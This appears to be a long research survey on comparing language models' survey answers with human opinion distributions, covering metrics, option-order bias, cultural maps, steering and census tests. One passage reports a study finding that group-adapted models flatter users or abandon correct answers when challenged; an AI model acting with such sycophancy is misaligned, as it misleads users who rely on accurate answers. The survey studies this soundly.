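*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tests three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 158 OpinionQA items about gender, using three formats. The first is the original multiple choice, with the options in six different orders. In the second, each option becomes a statement, and the model rates its agreement on scales of 2 to 10 points. In the third, the model answers freely, without options, and a larger model assigns the reply to one of Pew's categories. Each model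 answers every version ten times, and the paper compares the answers with those of the American public as a whole.

The ranking of the models reversed when the answer format changed. Mistral-7B was closest to the public in multiple choice and free text and furthest from it on the agreement scales, while Gemma-3-12B showed the opposite pattern. The order of the options also affected all three models, and no single order was best for all of them. These results don't contradict the stable rankings found by Santurkar and colleagues, who tried one shuffled order per item and never changed the format, but they do show that such a limited check could rule out little.

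All the models looked closer to people on the agreement scales, but much of the difference comes from how the researchers convert ratings into a distribution. They average the ratings for each statement and rescale the averages to add up to 1. For example, a model might always pick "very safe" in multiple choice but rate the four answers 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 on the agreement scale. Those ratings rescale to 0.44, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.11, so the same model's total variation distance from the group in the safety example falls from 0.6 to 0.08. A person can agree with several statements to some degree, but Pew made its respondents choose one.

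In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked what else changes when a developer makes a model answer like a particular group. They rewrote OpinionQA items as questions that a user might type into a chatbot, and generated replies arguing for each option. They used three methods to adapt four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to each of 13 groups, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status, which produced 156 adapted models. The methods were naming the group in the prompt, training on replies that argue for the group's most common answer, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour those replies over replies that argue for another option.

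The score is the share of held-out questions on which the model prefers the group's most common answer. The results below are averages over the four models on questions where the groups' most common answers differ.

| Method | Picks its own group's most common answer | Picks another group's |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Group named in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Training on preferred replies | 37.7% | 30.3% |
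| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

Naming the group had almost no effect, which fits the modest effect of steering in 2023. DPO worked best, but not equally well for every group. The models initially matched Democrats better than Republicans, and after the same amount of training for both, the gap had roughly doubled. They also initially matched men better than women, but after training they matched women better.

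Zhao and colleagues then measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, using tests that named no group. Some tests used posts from an online forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and recorded how warmly the model affirmed the writer. Others asked factual questions and recorded whether the model abandoned a correct answer when challenged. Models trained on Democrats' answers gave up correct answers less often and affirmed writers more, though the rise in affirmation appeared in only three of the four models. Models trained on Republicans' answers affirmed writers less. An adapted model's score often rose on one of the seven measures and fell on another, so averaging the measures hid at least half of the change. Zhao and colleagues add that affirming a writer may reflect a group's views, such as those about family duties,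 rather than deference to the user.

This score considers only the most common answer to each question, and the paper explicitly makes no claim about the spread of opinion within a group. A completely collapsed model, which always gives the same answer to a given question, could score 100%. The score therefore measures how well a chatbot could represent a group's plurality rather than the average divergence.

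The same is true of ADA-Met, the "absolute distance alignment metric" from *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025). The study used 400 rules of thumb about social and moral behaviour, each judged by 50 Americans from a pool of 100 annotators. The task was to estimate what share of people would agree with the rule, on a five-point scale from under 1% to over 90%. ADA-Met counts the steps between the model's single answer and the group's most common answer, then averages over the rules, so scores run from 0 (a perfect match) to 4. It does not compare distributions, so a model can score closer to the group than the group's own members do on average. On the safety question, a model that answers "very safe" would score 0, while a randomly chosen member of the group would score 1.0 on average.

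All 11 models, all from 2024 or earlier, were closest to people under 40, those who had never married and those without children. The paper concludes that models align with younger and wealthier people, but its results on income are mixed. Eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, while GPT-4o and two Gemini models were closest to those earning under $30,000. There were also only 100 annotators, so the most common answer in any one income bracket comes from few people.

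The wording of the prompt also had large effects. On rules taken from a confessions forum, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.77 with a plain prompt, the second-best result of the 11. It scored 2.56, the worst, when the prompt described the options in more detail. Estimating how many people would agree with a rule is a different task from giving one's own view of it, and a model could estimate agreement well without giving views that resemble anyone's.

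### Whether a model should match a population

Galarnyk and colleagues treat distance from a group as a failure of inclusion that developers should fix. Santurkar and colleagues are more careful. They call their data set "a probe rather than a benchmark", meaning it helps people notice when a model misrepresents someone. They warn developers against simply maximizing the score, because a perfect match would also reproduce a population's prejudices. Steering a model to adapt to each user's group could deepen polarization. In a policy brief, Santurkar and colleagues add that they do not explore whether or when anyone should want models to align with human opinions.

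A model can't match every group at once, because the groups' answers differ. If two groups have an alignment of 0.8 with each other, the distance between them is 0.2, and the distances from any single answer distribution to the two groups must add up to at least 0.2. Its average alignment with them therefore can't exceed 0.9.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three things people may want from a model when opinions differ. With distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as the population does, which is what the average divergence measures. With steerable pluralism, the model answers from a particular group's standpoint on request. With Overton pluralism, a single reply sets out the range of reasonable positions. The labels are easy to mix up. For example, Wu and Bodhwani reclassify one study's stated goal from distributional to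 Overton because the study measures whether all the positions are covered, not how often each one appears.

Some researchers do try to make models match the distribution of human answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) starts from the premise that alignment should account for differences in people's values, and it uses survey data on how people answered each question to bring a model's answers closer to theirs. Its criticism of existing research is that many studies audit the mismatch but few try to fix it.

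*Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues against matching a model's probabilities to the share of people who hold each belief. For example, if 10% of people believe the Earth is flat, a model with access to the evidence shouldn't give that belief a probability of 10%. The paper also favors the Overton approach as more rational. A model that matches the population perfectly still gives each user one opinion, chosen effectively at random, and only someone who asked the same question many times would notice the variety.

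The flat-Earth argument is convincing for questions of fact but doesn't settle questions of value, and OpinionQA has both. One item asks whether organic fruit and vegetables are better for one's health, where evidence ought to count for more than the public's view. Another asks whether a decline in organized religion is good or bad for society. Others ask about the respondent's own life, such as how many of the guns at home are kept loaded or how far one trusts one's spouse with money. These questions don't apply to a chatbot, so matching the public on them is desirable only if the model is standing in for survey respondents. For that use, matching the distribution is clearly the right aim, false beliefs included, because a simulated public that left out people who believe the Earth is flat would give a pollster the wrong figure. A low average divergence over all 1,498 items is an odd goal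 for a chatbot that advises people.

Researchers also can't use the average divergence to grade a model that pursues the Overton aim, because the evaluation function has to return one value per answer and a reply that fairly sets out four positions doesn't choose any of them. Under OpinionQA's rules, they would have to force a choice of letter or count the reply as a refusal.

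## GlobalOpinionQA and later comparisons with national populations

OpinionQA compares models only with Americans. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries. Its data set, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice items with answers from people in many countries. Pew's Global Attitudes surveys supplied 2,203 of the items, and the World Values Survey supplied the other 353.

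The researchers worked at Anthropic and tested one model, an early chatbot from the company. Most of its training text was in English, and most of the people whose feedback shaped it were North American. Anthropic had also trained it on a short list of principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the US.

For each item, the model's answer distribution is the set of probabilities it gave to the option letters. The similarity score for a country is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution and the country's, averaged over items. For the model and group in the safety example, the score would be 0.53 with base-2 logarithms. Because this distance does not depend on the order of the options, "don't know" can stay in the comparison as an ordinary option.

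Pollsters don't ask every question in every country, so two countries' scores can be based on different questions. This may account for part of the difference between the scores.

### Default, country and translated prompts

In the first experiment, Durmus and colleagues gave the model each question as the pollsters had worded it. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but even the most similar populations can still differ considerably from the model. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. The total variation distance between the model and the Americans, the closest of the three groups, is therefore at least 0.40 on this question.

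In the second experiment, the prompt also asked how someone from a given country would answer. Across the six countries used, the model's answers generally became most similar to those of the country in the prompt, but the adjustment was rough on individual items. About 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model assigned this answer 0.8% by default, which was 30 points too low, and 73.9% when the prompt mentioned Russia, which was 43 points too high. With Russia in the prompt, it also assigned 0.5% to "morally acceptable", compared with 42.1% of Russians. On another item, the model agreed by default that most people are better off in a free market, as did most Turkish respondents, but it disagreed when the prompt mentioned Turkey.

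In the third experiment, the model translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish and answered them in those languages. Native speakers rated samples of the translations between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5. The model's answers did not become more similar to those of people in countries where these languages are spoken. One question was which country respondents would trust most to stop the killing of innocent people abroad. The model chose Russia when the question was in English and the prompt specified Russia, but it chose the United States when the question was in Russian and the prompt specified no country.

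### Countries as points on a map

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) instead used the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, on which political scientists place countries by their values. Many later studies have copied this approach. The map's horizontal axis runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. The vertical axis runs from traditional values to secular ones. The study eventually covered five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024), and 107 countries and territories.

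The position of a country depends on ten survey items, including happiness, trust in other people, the importance of God and the justifiability of abortion. Researchers take the country's average answer to each item, standardise the averages, and use principal component analysis to find the two weighted sums that capture the most variation between countries. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, who repeated the study with more models, give the last step, which fits these sums to the published map:

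x = 1.81 · PC₁ + 0.38 and y = 1.61 · PC₂ − 0.01

A model's answers go through the same calculation, and the model's cultural distance from a country is the straight-line distance between their points.

Without a country in the prompt, all five models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the prompt asked GPT-4o to answer as an average person born and living in a given country, its average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell for 71% of countries with GPT-4o and for 81% with GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan.

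The map is easy to read, but a point on it contains much less information than a set of answer distributions. First, it leaves out disagreement within a country. Czolgowski and Iyasele found that Gemma3-12B, an American model, answered 7 almost every time to the question about God when it answered as an American. The American mean is 6.7, so the averages differ by only 0.3 points. But the normalised Wasserstein distance between the distributions is 0.293, or 2.6 points, because 39% of Americans answer 10 and many others answer 1.

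The map also lets errors on different items cancel. It reduces ten averages to two coordinates, so the averages can change in eight independent ways without moving the point. A model could overstate a country's religiosity, understate its national pride and still have the same position on the map as the country. This is the pooling problem from the first section, since the calculation combines items before it measures distance.

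Countries near the global average also have an advantage. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Gao and colleagues (2025) had ten models play an average person from each of 20 countries, in 20 languages. The models answered a 24-question survey by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores each country on six dimensions. Their scores stayed moderate whatever the country. They came closest to India's true scores, mainly because India is near the global average.

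To correct for this, the researchers divide a country's distance from the global average by the models' distance from the country. A model that always gave the global average would have a ratio of 1 for every country. The ratio was 1.99 for the United States, 1.13 for Germany and 1.02 for India, but it was below 1 for 15 of the 20 countries. For those 15, the global average was closer to the country's answers than the models' answers were.

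### Religion and language in Asia

Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, returned to comparing full distributions, using Pew surveys on religion and society from 12 Asian countries and territories. They used OpinionQA's alignment score alongside Jensen–Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance, another measure that ignores the order of the options. GPT-4o-mini's alignment was 95.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 94.6% on questions that didn't mention religion, and both scored about 90% on questions that did.

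The paper concludes that the models do worst on religion, but its breakdown by topic is less clear. GPT-4o-mini scored lower on demographics (88.8%) than on religion (90.2%), and Gemini scored slightly lower on a mixed group of other questions (89.5%) than on religion (89.9%). Much of the contrast between religion and other topics comes from the high scores on government and politics.

Human translators put the questions into local languages, and three smaller models then answered them in both versions. All three came closer to the public in the local language:

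| Model and language | Jensen–Shannon, English prompt | Jensen–Shannon, local prompt | Hellinger, English → local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B, Sinhala (Sri Lanka) | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B, Korean (South Korea) | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, Chinese (Taiwan) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 → 0.86 |

This is better news about translation than Durmus and colleagues had, though Hellinger distance hardly changed, so the improvement depends on the measure.

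The same table gives Llama-3.2 an alignment of 0.95 with Taiwan, which seems to contradict the divergence of 0.88. The two figures can't come from the same questions. Total variation is never smaller than Jensen–Shannon divergence to base 2, so a divergence of 0.88 means that at least 88% of the answers would have to move by at least one option. With five options, the alignment could then be at most 0.78. The 0.95 presumably comes from the non-religious questions, for which the text reports the high scores.

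### Home countries and the side effects of training

Czolgowski and Iyasele tested whether a Chinese model matches Chinese people best, using the question about God and models from three countries. They used Slovakia in place of Poland, which was missing from the survey wave. The table shows the normalised Wasserstein distance, averaged over personas.

| Model | American personas | Slovak personas | Chinese personas |
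|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B (US) | 0.293 | 0.306 | 0.199 |
| Bielik-11B (Poland) | 0.288 | 0.249 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.348 | 0.286 | 0.436 |

No model's answers were closest to those of people in its own country, and the Chinese model's distance from Chinese respondents was the largest of all. It repeatedly answered 7 or 8, while 52% of Chinese respondents answered 1.

Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute the low distances for China in the other two rows to the shape of the Chinese distribution. When half a population gives one answer, a model that keeps repeating an answer can get close to that population's distribution, though it can't do so for Americans. The repeated answer must be roughly right, as Qwen's results show. They also describe Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every persona, including Chinese ones, but that can't be right because the Chinese mean is 2.8. Such a model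 would have a distance of at least 0.47, and the table lists 0.199.

They then trained Bielik further on the five personas it matched worst, all American. The training data covered 236 questions on subjects other than religion. For each persona, the researchers paired every question with the most common answer among real people of that description, which made 1,180 examples. On the question about God, the distance for those five personas fell by 16.8%. For Chinese personas it rose by 50.2% on average, and for Slovak ones it fell by 10.4%. Training had pushed Bielik's answers upwards for nearly everyone, which brought them closer to those of religious populations but further from those of a secular one. Afterwards, the five worst matches were all Chinese, most of them over 65. The average over all 58 untargeted personas showed no significant change, so a developer who checked only that figure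 would have missed the increase for Chinese personas. The same method failed on Qwen, whose distance from its five Chinese targets rose by 13.9%.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) found another side effect in *Aligned but Flattened*. They trained six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, then had each model answer as individual respondents it hadn't trained on. The alignment score is the average closeness of the model's answers to the respondents' own, on a scale from 0 to 100. The diversity score is the average difference between the model's answers for two people from different countries.

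Training raised alignment for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but reduced diversity. The untrained models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 on diversity and the trained ones between 0.5 and 10.6, compared with 37.9 for real people. The trained models used an average of 1.1 to 1.7 different options per question, while people used 3.6. When asked about trust in people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" for every persona, although 54% of people said "trust somewhat". Alignment rose and diversity fell within each model as it trained, but among the trained models, higher alignment was not significantly associated with lower diversity.

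Some of this trade-off comes from the alignment score, which compares single answers. As the first section showed, a model that can't predict an individual's answer scores best on such a measure by always giving the middle answer, so training can raise the score by removing variety. The diversity score mixes cultural differences with differences between individuals. In the safety example, two random members of the group differ by 1.08 steps on average, or 36 points on this scale. Two countries with that same distribution would score 36, almost as much as the human figure, despite having no cultural difference between them. The models did lose variety, but the score doesn't distinguish a loss of differences between countries from a loss of differences between individuals.

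### Three assumptions behind the comparisons

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question whether a model has a culture to measure. They argue that the usual studies of a model's culture make three assumptions. The first, stability, is that a model's apparent culture comes from the model, not the question format. The second, extrapolability, is that matching a culture on a few issues predicts matching it on others. The third, steerability, is that a prompt can reliably make a model answer as people from a given culture would. They tested all three on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

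The stability test used 180 GlobalOpinionQA items with four-point scales and complete answers from 15 countries. One comparison reversed the scale, and another varied whether models replied with an option's number or its text. With answers rescaled to a 0 to 1 range, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that. The true shifts may be larger, because the printed formula multiplies each format's mean by its share of the data before subtracting, so it returns half the difference when the two formats are of equal size.

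Khan and colleagues also tested preferences that a model shows without stating them. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in opposite styles, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The models then judged the letters. The researchers varied four things: whether the models compared the letters or rated each one alone, whether they explained themselves first, how many points the scale had, and whether the prompt called them a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Of the 24 combinations of change and dimension, 13 had a significant effect at the 1% level. Asking for an explanation had the largest effect, on long-term against short-term orientation. Changing the role is arguably a substantive change, since an applicant and a manager may reasonably want different letters, but the number of points on a scale shouldn't affect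 which letter is better.

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's survey on behalf of 65 countries, 13 countries per model. They sorted the countries into clusters using all six dimensions and then every smaller set, and measured how well the clusters agreed. Agreement was near chance with only one or two dimensions and rose above 0.8 with nearly all of them, where 1 is a perfect match. The countries' real scores showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that a few dimensions can't represent a whole culture, but not that language models have a defect. It also doesn't directly test whether a model that matches Japan on one topic matches Japan on another.

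To test steerability, Khan and colleagues had the models answer the 180 items as people from each of the 15 countries, using two kinds of prompt. One contained instructions from earlier research, and the other contained examples that an optimisation program had selected using half of the human data. They treated each set of answers as a list of numbers and measured the straight-line distance between lists. With the first prompt, the average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries, and with the second it was 1.94 times. They conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model prompted to imitate it.

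That conclusion needs qualifying, because the comparison seems to be between single answers and averages. GlobalOpinionQA has only the share of each country's people who chose each option, so a country's list presumably consists of average answers, while a model, like a real citizen, has to pick one option per item. Two countries' averages typically differ by 0.11 to 0.16 on these items, depending on how one reads the 0.114. In the safety example, members are typically 0.33 from their group's average. At that distance, a citizen chosen at random would have a ratio of 2 to 3, no better than the models with the optimised prompt.

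The 6.14 is harder to explain. It would put the models 0.7 to 1.0 away from people on a typical item, while random answers would be about 0.4 away. Failed steering shouldn't be that much worse than guessing, so something else probably contributes, perhaps a mismatch in how the study coded the scales.

### A case study in forced choice

Khan and colleagues also show how a single design choice can produce a striking conclusion. Earlier in 2025, Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o values American lives less than Chinese ones, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. Their prompts made the model choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another.

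Khan and colleagues compared all pairs of 11 countries in both directions, using two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in 100% of comparisons, so every country had the same score.

They interpret the first result as largely a product of the forced choice. Another interpretation is possible. A person who says that all lives are equal may still lean one way when made to choose, and the lean would be informative. Developers also train models to give the neutral answer to questions like this one, so it isn't obviously the more sincere of the two. The experiment does establish that the ranking of countries describes GPT-4o under forced choice, and that a paper which reports only one of the scales leaves out half of the result. (Khan and colleagues also averaged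 ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of preferences, so this is not an exact replication.)

### Which country findings hold up

Khan and colleagues say that the three assumptions they examine fail in general but may hold in particular cases. They recommend that researchers register their study designs in advance and try to overturn their own results. It therefore makes sense to consider each country finding separately.

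The general lean of the default answers is the best-supported result. Nguyen and Ahmad put the ten map questions to 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, in 30 wordings that varied the tone of the prompt and the description of the respondent. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. With neutral wording, the other ten were all in the self-expression half. Friendly and combative wordings moved the models further in that direction on average, so the lean isn't a product of the neutral tone. Durmus and colleagues had found a similar lean using another model, other questions and a different distance measure.

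A model's exact position is unreliable. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units, about the same as GPT-4o's average distance from a country in Tao and colleagues' study. A claim such as "closest to Finland" therefore means little unless it is reported with the spread of the model's positions over many wordings. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings for most of their models, but all ten had the same tone.

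Nguyen and Ahmad also compute a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The ratio's numerator is the standard deviation of a model's answers over repeated runs plus their standard deviation over wordings. Its denominator, σ_culture, is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so in those cases the noise was larger than the differences between models. This undermines rankings of the models, but not the finding that they lean the same way. If all the models leaned the same way by the same amount, σ_culture would be zero and the ratio infinite, however certain the lean was.

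Sukiennik and colleagues used a different design and also found that Chinese models matched the United States better than China, which gives some support to the finding that models don't favour their home country. But the figures for individual models in Czolgowski and Iyasele's table come from one question in one format, so they could easily change with another question or format. Their results on training are more reliable because they used the same question and prompt before and after. A quirk of the format is therefore less likely to explain why the Chinese and Slovak personas moved in opposite directions. It is still unclear whether translation helps, since a result from 2023 was negative and another, from three pairs of model and country, was positive.

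*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) partly addresses the question of steerability for newer models. It tested four models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 40 countries. Each model estimated what percentage of a country's people would choose each option, which avoids comparing single answers with averages. The models generally placed countries close to their most recent surveyed positions on the cultural map. Asking for percentages may also give more stable results. Daryani and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which the percentages from original and reworded prompts had correlations above 0.96.

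The models were less accurate about change. Their estimates for a country tended to be several years behind the latest survey, and when the prompt specified a year, they reproduced only part of the movement since earlier surveys. They also rarely reproduced reversals, where a country had turned back towards its earlier values. The models supplied whole distributions, but the study reduced these to averages to place them on the map. It therefore shows that current models can roughly estimate a country's average position, but not whether they can estimate how much its people disagree.

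## The US census test: when the gap reflects the group more than the model

A model can seem close to a group just because the group's answers are evenly spread. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner argue in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (posted in 2023, published in 2024) that this explains many of the group rankings in earlier studies. They tested models on the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau questionnaire on topics such as sex, education, health insurance and income. A language model has no sex or income, so its answers can't be right or wrong. But the survey is useful for testing the method because the answers of about 3.2 million people show very precisely how Americans respond.

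### Answers that hardly depend on the question

The researchers put 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 survey to 43 models, from small ones with 110 million parameters up to GPT-4. They read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters, as in OpinionQA. They measured spread with normalised entropy, scaled so that an even split gives 1 however many options there are.

Americans' answers vary much more on some census questions than on others. The answers on sex are almost evenly split, while most people answer no to having given birth in the past 12 months. Yet a given base model's answers had about the same entropy on both questions. Entropy depended mainly on the model's size, with larger models spreading their answers more evenly. The researchers therefore suspected that the models were responding more to the format of the questions than to their content.

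They tested this by measuring **A-bias**, a model's tendency to pick the option labelled "A":

A-bias = P(model picks "A") − 1/k

Here k is the number of options, and P is the average probability of "A" over different orders of the options. Since each answer is labelled "A" equally often, a model that responds only to content has an A-bias of 0. On a two-option question, a model that always picks "A" has an A-bias of 0.5, and one that never does has −0.5. All the models had substantial A-bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer often put nearly all their probability on one letter. This explains why entropy had risen with model size. Tuned models were about as biased as base models.

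In these prompts, the option labelled "A" also comes first, so A-bias could come from the letter, the position or both. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled letters and positions independently on older base models. The letter mattered on more questions than the position did, and the effect of position shrank more as models grew. They suspected that models favour "A" because so many English sentences start with it. When they relabelled option B as "I", an even more common first word, small models preferred "I". Using labels of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, somewhat reduced the effect of the letter but increased the effect of position.

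### Averaging over orders

The researchers corrected for these biases by asking each question with its options in every possible order and averaging the probabilities for each answer. They capped the number of orders at 5,000 for the longest questions and at 50 for OpenAI's models, to save money. For example, suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.8 on the question about sex, whatever "A" stands for. Its answers appear to describe a population that is 80% male when "male" is listed first and 20% male when "female" is listed first, which averages to 50%.

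After this correction, the normalised entropy of base models was close to 1 on every question, and the trend with size disappeared. The correction always produces a uniform distribution for a model that responds only to letters and positions, because each answer appears equally often in each position. The near-uniform results therefore show that the questions' content had little influence on base models' answers, not that the models had balanced views.

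The correction also has a side effect on models that do respond to content. Suppose position decides a share b of a model's answers, and the rest follow a distribution p that depends on content. If position is equally influential in every order, then

corrected share of an answer = (1 − b) × p + b / k

If p is 90% for one of two options and position decides half the answers, the corrected share is 70%. Averaging removes the preference for a position, but it also makes the model's answers look more evenly split than its content-based answers are. A researcher who reports only the corrected distribution can't tell a model that splits 70/30 on content alone from one that splits 90/10 on content but answers by position half the time. Reporting how much the answers changed between orders would help distinguish them.

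### Closer to uniform than to any state

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then computed the average KL divergence from each model's corrected answers to those of the whole census population, each of the 50 states and a uniform baseline. All the models were closer to the uniform baseline than to the country or any state. Tuning made a model's entropy vary more between questions, but it clearly brought answers closer to the census only in models with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest to the census overall, but its answers were closer to the census than to the uniform baseline on only 6 of the 25 questions.

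The wording of the prompt doesn't seem to be responsible. The researchers tried eight other prompts on the models with public weights, including one that asked the model to answer as if it lived in an American household, and got very similar results.

The figure of 6 out of 25 shows that GPT-4's answers were flatter than the public's on most questions. It doesn't show that those answers carried no information about the public, or that a uniform guess would have predicted the census better on the other 19 questions. Suppose 90% of people answer yes and a model gives yes a probability of 65%. The KL divergence from the model is 0.05 nats to uniform and 0.23 nats to the people, so the model counts as nearer to uniform. But the divergence from uniform to the people is 0.51 nats, so the model is a much better estimate than an even split. On a question where people are almost evenly split, such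 as sex, a model could match them nearly perfectly and still count as nearer to uniform.

The researchers also had models fill in the whole questionnaire, showing them their earlier answers as they went. Each model did this 100,000 times, except for GPT-4, which did it 500 times. A classifier then distinguished each model's forms from real ones with more than 90% accuracy. The paper concludes that the total variation (TV) distance between the two sets of forms is above 0.9, but this treats the accuracy as the distance. As the first section explained, the best possible accuracy is ½ + ½ TV when half the forms are real, so 90% accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.8, which is still very large.

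### Why evenly divided groups seem better represented

A model that answers 50/50 on every yes-or-no question has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats to a group that splits 60/40 and 0.51 nats to one that splits 90/10. The model uses no information about either group, yet it scores much closer to the first. Its distance from a group depends only on how the group answers, so ranking groups by that distance mostly sorts them by how divided they are.

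The same effect appears with measures other than KL divergence. The total variation distances are 0.1 and 0.4, and with two options the normalised Wasserstein distances are the same, so the model's OpinionQA alignment would be 0.9 with the first group and 0.6 with the second. The effect also makes the model appear closer to a whole public than to the groups within it, because pooling groups that disagree makes the answers more even.

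In the census data, the groups with the highest entropy had the lowest divergence for any given model, and different models ranked the groups in similar ways. This pattern appeared even before the correction for order. The correction mattered more for comparisons between models, because many of the differences between them disappeared once it cancelled out their biases toward certain letters and positions.

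### Which earlier findings this explains

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on OpinionQA's 60 American groups and on 60 national populations from GlobalOpinionQA, using each data set's own measure of similarity. Again, the models tended to be more similar to groups whose answers had higher entropy, particularly after the correction. Every model they tested was more similar to the uniform baseline than to any demographic group or country.

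This explains the base models' ranking in OpinionQA well. The groups these models match best (people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics) have the most even answers among the income, ideology and religion groups. Widowed people and people aged 65 and over, whom every model matched poorly, have the least even answers among the marital status and age groups.

A correlation with entropy wouldn't be enough to show that the gap reflects the group more than the model, because a model with moderate opinions would also be closest to moderates, whose answers might be evenly spread for other reasons. The base models' corrected answers are stronger evidence, since they were almost uniform and so showed little sign of any opinion.

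The explanation is less convincing for OpenAI's tuned models, whose answers were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. The paper suggests that this resemblance could also be an artefact of option order and labelling. But the researchers left OpenAI's models out of the reanalysis of the opinion surveys because of the cost, so they didn't test the suggestion on those models. One of them, text-davinci-003, had concentrated its answers to each question on a single option, which is about as far from uniform as possible. Shuffling the options had also hardly changed which groups the models resembled.

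Some open models were exceptions too. Before the correction, group entropy didn't predict the alignment of Llama 2 70B Chat or of two tuned Llama 3 models on the Pew questions. These three models had used the most computing power in their initial training. Llama 2 70B Chat seems to have matched the other models after the correction, but the exceptions suggest that the pattern might weaken in more capable models.

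The near-uniform answers also don't show that models lack knowledge about Americans. In Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, two of the same researchers and a colleague used the same survey in a different way. They described a person to a model and asked, for instance, whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The option probabilities of 17 models were good at ranking people from less to more likely to do so, but bad as probabilities. Base models were too unsure, while tuned models were too confident. When Cruz and colleagues instead asked tuned models to state a number, the probabilities were much closer to the true frequencies. (The next section compares such ways of reading answers.)

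### Option order in newer models

Models that answer in text are still affected by the order of the options, but don't always favour the first one. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, put 62 World Values Survey questions to nine tuned models, 25 times each, with the options in the original order and in reverse. All nine chose an option more often when it came last. Llama-3.1-8B chose an option more than 20 times as often when it was last as when it was first. Each option kept its number when the list was reversed, so only its position changed. This may partly explain why the result differs from A-bias, which mixes the effect of position with that of the letter.

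Williams and colleagues found a similar preference for later options in Phi-3-mini, a small model. Reversing the options moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about two points on the ten-point question about God, so they reversed the options in half of their samples. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, describes the size of option-order bias as well established but its direction as disputed. It recommends varying the order as the only workable remedy when a company's interface returns just text.

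Larger models are usually more stable. Rupprecht and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave exactly the same distribution of answers after a change to the prompt, while the smallest Llama rarely did. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved the correct answer through all four positions on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and compared accuracy. With no worked examples or reasoning, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost no gap when it reasoned at length before answering. However, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points on Chinese questions, even when it was prompted to think step by step.

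These results are only partly reassuring for opinion surveys. A model that can identify the correct answer will usually choose it wherever it appears, but when two opinions are equally acceptable, even a slight bias toward one position in the list of options can decide the answer.

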